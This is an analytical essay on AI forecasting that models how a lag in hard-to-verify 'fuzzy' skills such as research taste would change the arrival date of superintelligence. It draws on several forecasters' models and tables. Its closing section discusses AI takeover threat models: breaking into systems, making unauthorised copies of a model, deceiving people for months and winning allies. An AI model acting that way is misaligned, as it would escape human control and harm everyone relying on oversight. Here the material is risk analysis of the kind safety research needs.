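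But he also understood that much of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, which very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up a lot. With moderately better judgement, AIs could become such engineers, working alone for months on large parts of a project while people supplied ideas and some of the taste.

Such AIs would fail the AI Futures Project's test for a SAR, which requires the taste of top researchers. They might still come close to meeting the plain definition of a SAR, since a company could conceivably prefer a vast number of fast, mediocre researchers to the best people working without AI. This preference is more likely if small experiments are a good guide to large ones.

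## How much later would superintelligence come if fuzzy skills lag?

A lag in fuzzy skills might delay superintelligence by only a year or two if AI research keeps accelerating, but by four years or more if research continues at its current pace.

Suppose the checkable skills that superintelligence requires need another four years of progress at the 2025 pace. Suppose also that the fuzzy skills have equally far to go but improve a third as fast, so they need 12 years at that pace. If progress stays at twice the 2025 pace, the checkable skills arrive in two years and the fuzzy ones in six.

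Now suppose the pace starts at 2x and doubles every year. After t years, total progress, counted in years at the 2025 pace, is:

progress = 2 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

The total reaches 4 years' worth of progress after about 1.3 years, when the checkable skills arrive, and 12 years' worth after about 2.4 years, when the fuzzy skills arrive. The fuzzy skills need three times as much progress but arrive only 13 months later, because the pace rises from nearly 5x to over 10x in between.

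| Pace of progress | Checkable skills arrive | Fuzzy skills arrive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1x | 4 years | 12 years | 8 years |
| Stays at 2x | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| Rises from 2x to 4x in the first year, then stays there | 1.3 years | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| Starts at 2x and doubles every year | 1.3 years | 2.4 years | 1.1 years |

If the pace of progress doubles every year, skills that improve a third as fast as the others arrive at most log₂(3), or about 1.6, years later, however far both have to go. For skills that improve a tenth as fast, the limit is about 3.3 years.

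Slow progress on fuzzy skills therefore doesn't justify a very late forecast by itself. Erdil's median for full automation, given on Patel's podcast, is 2040. If AI improved steadily at twice its 2025 pace, it would make as much progress by then as in about 27 years at the 2025 pace. If the pace doubled every year, it would make the same progress by spring 2030. Erdil's date makes sense mainly because he doubts that the acceleration will continue.

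### Could the lag stop the acceleration?

The example assumes that the pace of research doesn't depend on fuzzy skills, but research may need good judgement to keep accelerating. If AI's weak judgement starts to hold research back after a year and the pace stalls at 4x, the fuzzy skills take 3.3 years instead of 2.4. If research can't accelerate at all without better judgement, the pace stays at 2x and the skills take six years. So the same weakness could mean a wait until anywhere from spring 2029 to the end of 2032, depending on how much the pace of research relies on judgement.

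One reason to expect such a brake is that research taste goes out of date. The post *Research is exploration* treats taste as a stock that researchers build up through experiments and lose as their field moves on. Each discovery takes them into less familiar territory, where their old rules of thumb work less well. A simple way to write this is:

change in taste = (learning from experiments) − (decay rate × pace × taste)

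Taste settles at the level where the two terms are equal. If the pace of research doubles but researchers learn no more from experiments than before, taste settles at half its previous level. To maintain its taste as research speeds up, an AI would have to run more experiments or learn more from each one.

AI could get a head start by learning from every textbook and expert interview. The post describes this as a one-time boost of limited value, because that knowledge goes out of date too. On the other hand, developers can train every copy of a model on the results of all the company's experiments, whereas a human researcher learns mostly from a few projects. Nobody has measured how fast taste decays in AI research, so it isn't clear how much this decay would slow progress.

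### ronbodkin's model

In November 2026, ronbodkin built a model in which fuzzy skills and the pace of research affect each other. It divides research into three steps:

1. Researchers, human or AI, run small experiments. Their judgement determines how good the experiments are.
2. They try the best result at full scale. **Transfer** is the share of the small-scale gain that still shows up in the measurements.
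3. The company gets something it really wants, such as a better or more innovative model. **Validity** is how well the measured gain reflects this real value.

Suppose a change improves a model's score by 10% in a small experiment. If transfer is 60%, the score improves by 6% at full scale. If validity is 50%, only half of that improvement is real, so the company gains 3%. Perfect transfer would raise this to 5%, and any further gain would require better validity.

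Research taste includes choosing small experiments whose results carry over to full scale and choosing metrics that track real value. ronbodkin expects AI to learn the first much more easily. Each full-scale run shows whether a small result carried over, so an AI can compare its prediction with the outcome and improve. It is much harder to judge whether a metric tracks real value, because that value is hard to measure, models may learn to game the metric, and some tests have to take place in the real world.

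In the main version of the model, AI's taste for transfer improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the AI Futures Model, but its taste for validity improves by only 0.5. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. If taste for validity also improves by 3, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, within a month of the AI Futures Model's median.

A sixfold difference in the speed of learning therefore delays superintelligence by 20 months. If progress were steady and validity alone determined the date, the wait from November 2026 would grow by 35 months, from seven to 42, and end in May 2030. The delay is shorter in the model because gains in research compound.

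The 0.5 is an assumption, and no one has measured how fast AI's taste for validity improves. One person built the model with help from Claude Fable 5.2 and published it in a forum post. Its most useful result is how the forecast date changes with the assumed value, rather than the February 2029 date itself.

We can roughly estimate other cases by drawing a curve through ronbodkin's two dates, which fit a pace that doubles about every 18 months. The other dates in the table come from that curve, not from the model.

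| Improvement in validity per year of progress at the 2025 pace | TED-AI arrives |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | June 2027 (ronbodkin) |
| 1.5 | About the end of 2027 |
| 1 | Spring 2028 |
| 0.5 | February 2029 (ronbodkin) |
| 0.25 | Early 2030 |
| 0.1 | Late 2031 |

If Greenblatt's guess that taste improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall also applies to validity, the rows for 1.5 and 1 apply, and the delay is only about five to ten months. The later dates in the table are probably too early, because the curve assumes that research accelerates equally fast in every row. With very poor validity, more of the measured progress would be worthless, so research would actually accelerate more slowly.

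The model also tracks how people divide their time between implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents. Its February 2029 forecast assumes that no one deliberately slows development. A rule that people must understand the research and remain accountable for it would give them more work, which would presumably delay TED-AI.

### A fixed delay, a slower rate or a ceiling

In the examples so far, fuzzy skills improve more slowly than checkable ones. They could also be held up for a fixed time by something that faster research can't speed up, or they could stop improving before they are good enough. The table applies each possibility to the opening example, in which checkable skills need four years of progress at the 2025 pace.

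| Fuzzy skills | Arrival at a steady 2x pace | Arrival if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| No lag | 2 years | 1.3 years |
| Fixed delay of two calendar years | 4 years | 3.3 years |
| Improve a third as fast | 6 years | 2.4 years |
| Ceiling below the level needed | Never | Never |

At a steady pace, the slower rate postpones superintelligence by twice as much as the fixed delay, but if research keeps accelerating, the fixed delay postpones it by almost twice as much as the slower rate. Someone who expects rapid acceleration therefore has less reason to worry about skills that improve slowly and more reason to worry about anything that takes a fixed amount of calendar time.

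**A fixed delay** can come from real-world testing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and agents that book travel. These systems have to learn from their failures in real situations, which takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix the problems.

The length of the delay depends on how many attempts are needed and how long each one takes. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, points out that a programmer's tools can return detailed error messages in milliseconds, while ordering a protein from a laboratory takes far longer. Better AI might not make the laboratory faster, but it might need fewer attempts. If each attempt takes three weeks, 20 attempts take more than a year and five take less than four months.

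People used to imagine that an AI could design working nanotechnology at the first attempt, seconds after becoming able to improve itself. Quinn contrasts this with an AI that gets there only after a lot of trial and error. People who agree about how fast AI will improve in a data centre could still expect very different delays, depending on which of these views they hold. Quinn complains that philosophers of science have done little to measure how complex different fields are, which makes the disagreement hard to settle.

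A lag can be constant without being a fixed delay in this sense. Suppose fuzzy skills improve as fast as checkable ones but are four years of progress behind. At a steady 2x pace, they arrive two calendar years later. If the pace doubles every year, they arrive eight months later. Estimates of the present lag, which run from a few months to two years, could therefore overstate the delay if progress accelerates rapidly.

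**A slower rate** of progress on fuzzy skills might be temporary if it comes from companies' priorities. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that companies trying to win the AI race want above all to automate AI research, and value other skills mainly as a way to earn or raise money. If so, AI may be behind in management or medicine partly because companies haven't tried very hard, and it could catch up quickly once they do.

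This excuse is less plausible for weak research taste, because the companies already badly want AI to have good taste. The same post argues that easy gains in automating AI research are unlikely to remain, since everyone is looking for them. A lag in research taste is therefore a worse sign than an equal lag in legal judgement. It also causes more delay, because it holds back the SAR that is supposed to help AI learn everything else.

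**A ceiling** on fuzzy skills would change the forecasts most, because acceleration can't help a skill that has stopped improving. Narayanan argues that people will keep the work nobody can specify, but he doesn't base this on a ceiling in AI's skills. His own team found weak creativity and judgement in AI agents, and he thinks developers could overcome those weaknesses soon.

That argument supports a lasting role for people better than it supports a limit on AI's abilities. An AI could in principle learn to do work that nobody has specified, as a new employee does by watching colleagues. People might also keep the work to stay in control, even if AI had the skill to do it.

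Slow progress can also easily look like a ceiling, because pass/fail scores can hide steady improvement, as they did in *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*. A skill that scores zero for several years could have hit a limit or could be halfway to passing. A judge with systematic errors could create a real ceiling, but perhaps only until developers find a better judge.

### What do four more years of trends amount to?

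Todd expects AI to become superhuman at many fuzzy tasks after about four more years of existing trends, and doesn't expect a ceiling. The implied date depends on which trends Todd means and whether progress keeps accelerating.

| Four years of progress at | Pace stays at 2x | Pace starts at 2x and doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| The 2x pace of late 2026 | End of 2030 | Late 2028 |
| The slower 2025 pace | End of 2028 | Early 2028 |

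Both readings are reasonable. "Existing trends" most naturally means the current pace, but much of Todd's evidence covers about three years, mostly before METR's estimated acceleration. Even the latest of these dates is only a year or two later than the forecasts Todd defends.

Superintelligence also requires more than being superhuman at many fuzzy tasks. If the remaining tasks need another two years of progress at the current pace, and that pace holds, superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2032. The last tasks might take much longer, since they would presumably have the least data and the slowest feedback.

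Todd's faster route, more efficient learning algorithms, would greatly shorten the delay if fuzzy skills improve at a slower rate than other skills. It would help much less if fuzzy skills lag by a fixed amount of time. If they hit a ceiling, new algorithms would remove it only if the old algorithm caused it.

### From 20% of tasks to 100%

Davidson studied an earlier version of this question in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. To count as able to automate a task, AI must be good enough at it, cheap enough to be profitable and available in enough copies, and organisations must be able to adopt it within a year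 if they make that a priority.

Davidson places all tasks on a single scale, based on the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do them. The best guess is that training an AI to do all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do the first 20%, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible. On this scale, a fuzzy skill is just one that needs much more effective compute.

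The wait depends on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson worked this out in stages.

| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows about threefold a year, with no help from AI | 8 years |
| A more careful model of human investment and its bottlenecks | 12 years |
| The same model, with AI helping in research and the wider economy | 5 years |
| Median of many simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 years |

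AI's help cuts the wait from 12 years to five. As in the opening example, acceleration brings the slowest skills forward the most. Davidson was very uncertain, giving a 10% chance that the period would last less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. Davidson expected superintelligence to arrive less than a year after AI that matches professionals at all cognitive tasks. Such AI would increase research effort more than tenfold, and the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about once a year.

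A few stubborn tasks needn't hold everything up in this framework. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson sets the bottleneck parameter, ρ, to −0.5. (This is the same ρ as in the formula for labour and chips.) If AI does an unlimited amount of work on tasks with a combined weight of s, and people do the rest at their old speed, then:

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)²

With Davidson's substitution parameter of −0.5, output can rise at most fourfold if AI can do half the work, and at most a hundredfold if it can do 90%. Amdahl's law gives limits of twofold and tenfold. Two people could therefore agree that 10% of research needs human judgement and still disagree tenfold about how fast the research could go. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson took −0.5 from the most similar cases in economics, but no existing industry has millions of AI workers waiting for a few people.

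The framework leaves out the main reasons to expect a lag. It models software and computing power but not data, training environments, or delays between developing and using AI. Davidson adjusted the final estimate by eye to account for those delays. If Reed is right that most of the missing data has to come from using AI throughout the economy, three years is too short. But Davidson also expected investment in AI to take off only around 2034, and in 2023 Astral Codex Ten already thought that was much too late.

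We can't add three years to today's date, either, because nobody knows whether AI has reached 20%. Davidson estimated that this much automation could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, but in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of about $100 billion a year. AI may still be far from 20%, or organisations may be using only a small part of what it can already do.

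The length of the wait also depends on the end point chosen. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait. Cotra's earliest milestone, "adequacy", is reached when machines can just barely keep a field going without people. Tractors and harvesters have not yet reached it in farming. A much stricter milestone for AI research is reached when firing all of a company's technical staff would slow its technical progress by less than 25%.

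If fuzzy skills are weak, these two milestones could come far apart in time. An AI with poor research taste might soon reach adequacy by trying huge numbers of ideas that are easy to test, although much of the work would be wasted. It would reach the second milestone only when people's judgement added little to its own.

### What would a lag not postpone?

Weak fuzzy skills wouldn't postpone superhuman ability in mathematics, programming and other checkable fields. In the opening example, AI reaches that ability within two years, whether it gains fuzzy skills in two years or never does. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in spring 2026, expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at easily checked software tasks that take people years or decades. But he thought AI was unlikely to fully automate AI research before 2029.

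An AI could pose some serious risks with little more than programming skill. Success at attacking a computer system is fairly easy to check, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and an AI can practise on copies of the software. Quinn notes that many people accept devastating cyberattacks as a natural result of AI improving itself but struggle to imagine how it would help with biological weapons or robots. Slow feedback from the physical world could delay some of those other dangers, but it would barely delay cyberattacks.

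The risk of theft doesn't depend on the models' judgement either. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A model that is superhuman only at programming would also be worth stealing, and a lag in its other skills wouldn't make it harder to copy.

It is less clear whether a lag would postpone the loss of human control. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Breaking into computers and making unauthorised copies of a model are mostly technical problems, but deceiving people for months, winning allies and adapting a long plan when something goes wrong take fuzzy skills. An AI that was bad at these fuzzy tasks would probably be easier to stop, but people couldn't count on it being bad at all of them. Smith doubts that people discussing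 AI safety are even asking the right question when they ask whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

A lag could also make the period before superintelligence more dangerous in one respect. Baig and colleagues point out that automating safety research will require skill at tasks that are hard to verify, such as coming up with and evaluating research ideas. Making models more efficient relies much more on measurements. If fuzzy skills lag, AI may help companies build stronger models well before it can help them judge whether those models are safe. A two-year delay would give human safety researchers more time, but they would also have stronger models to assess and little help from AI with the hardest judgements.
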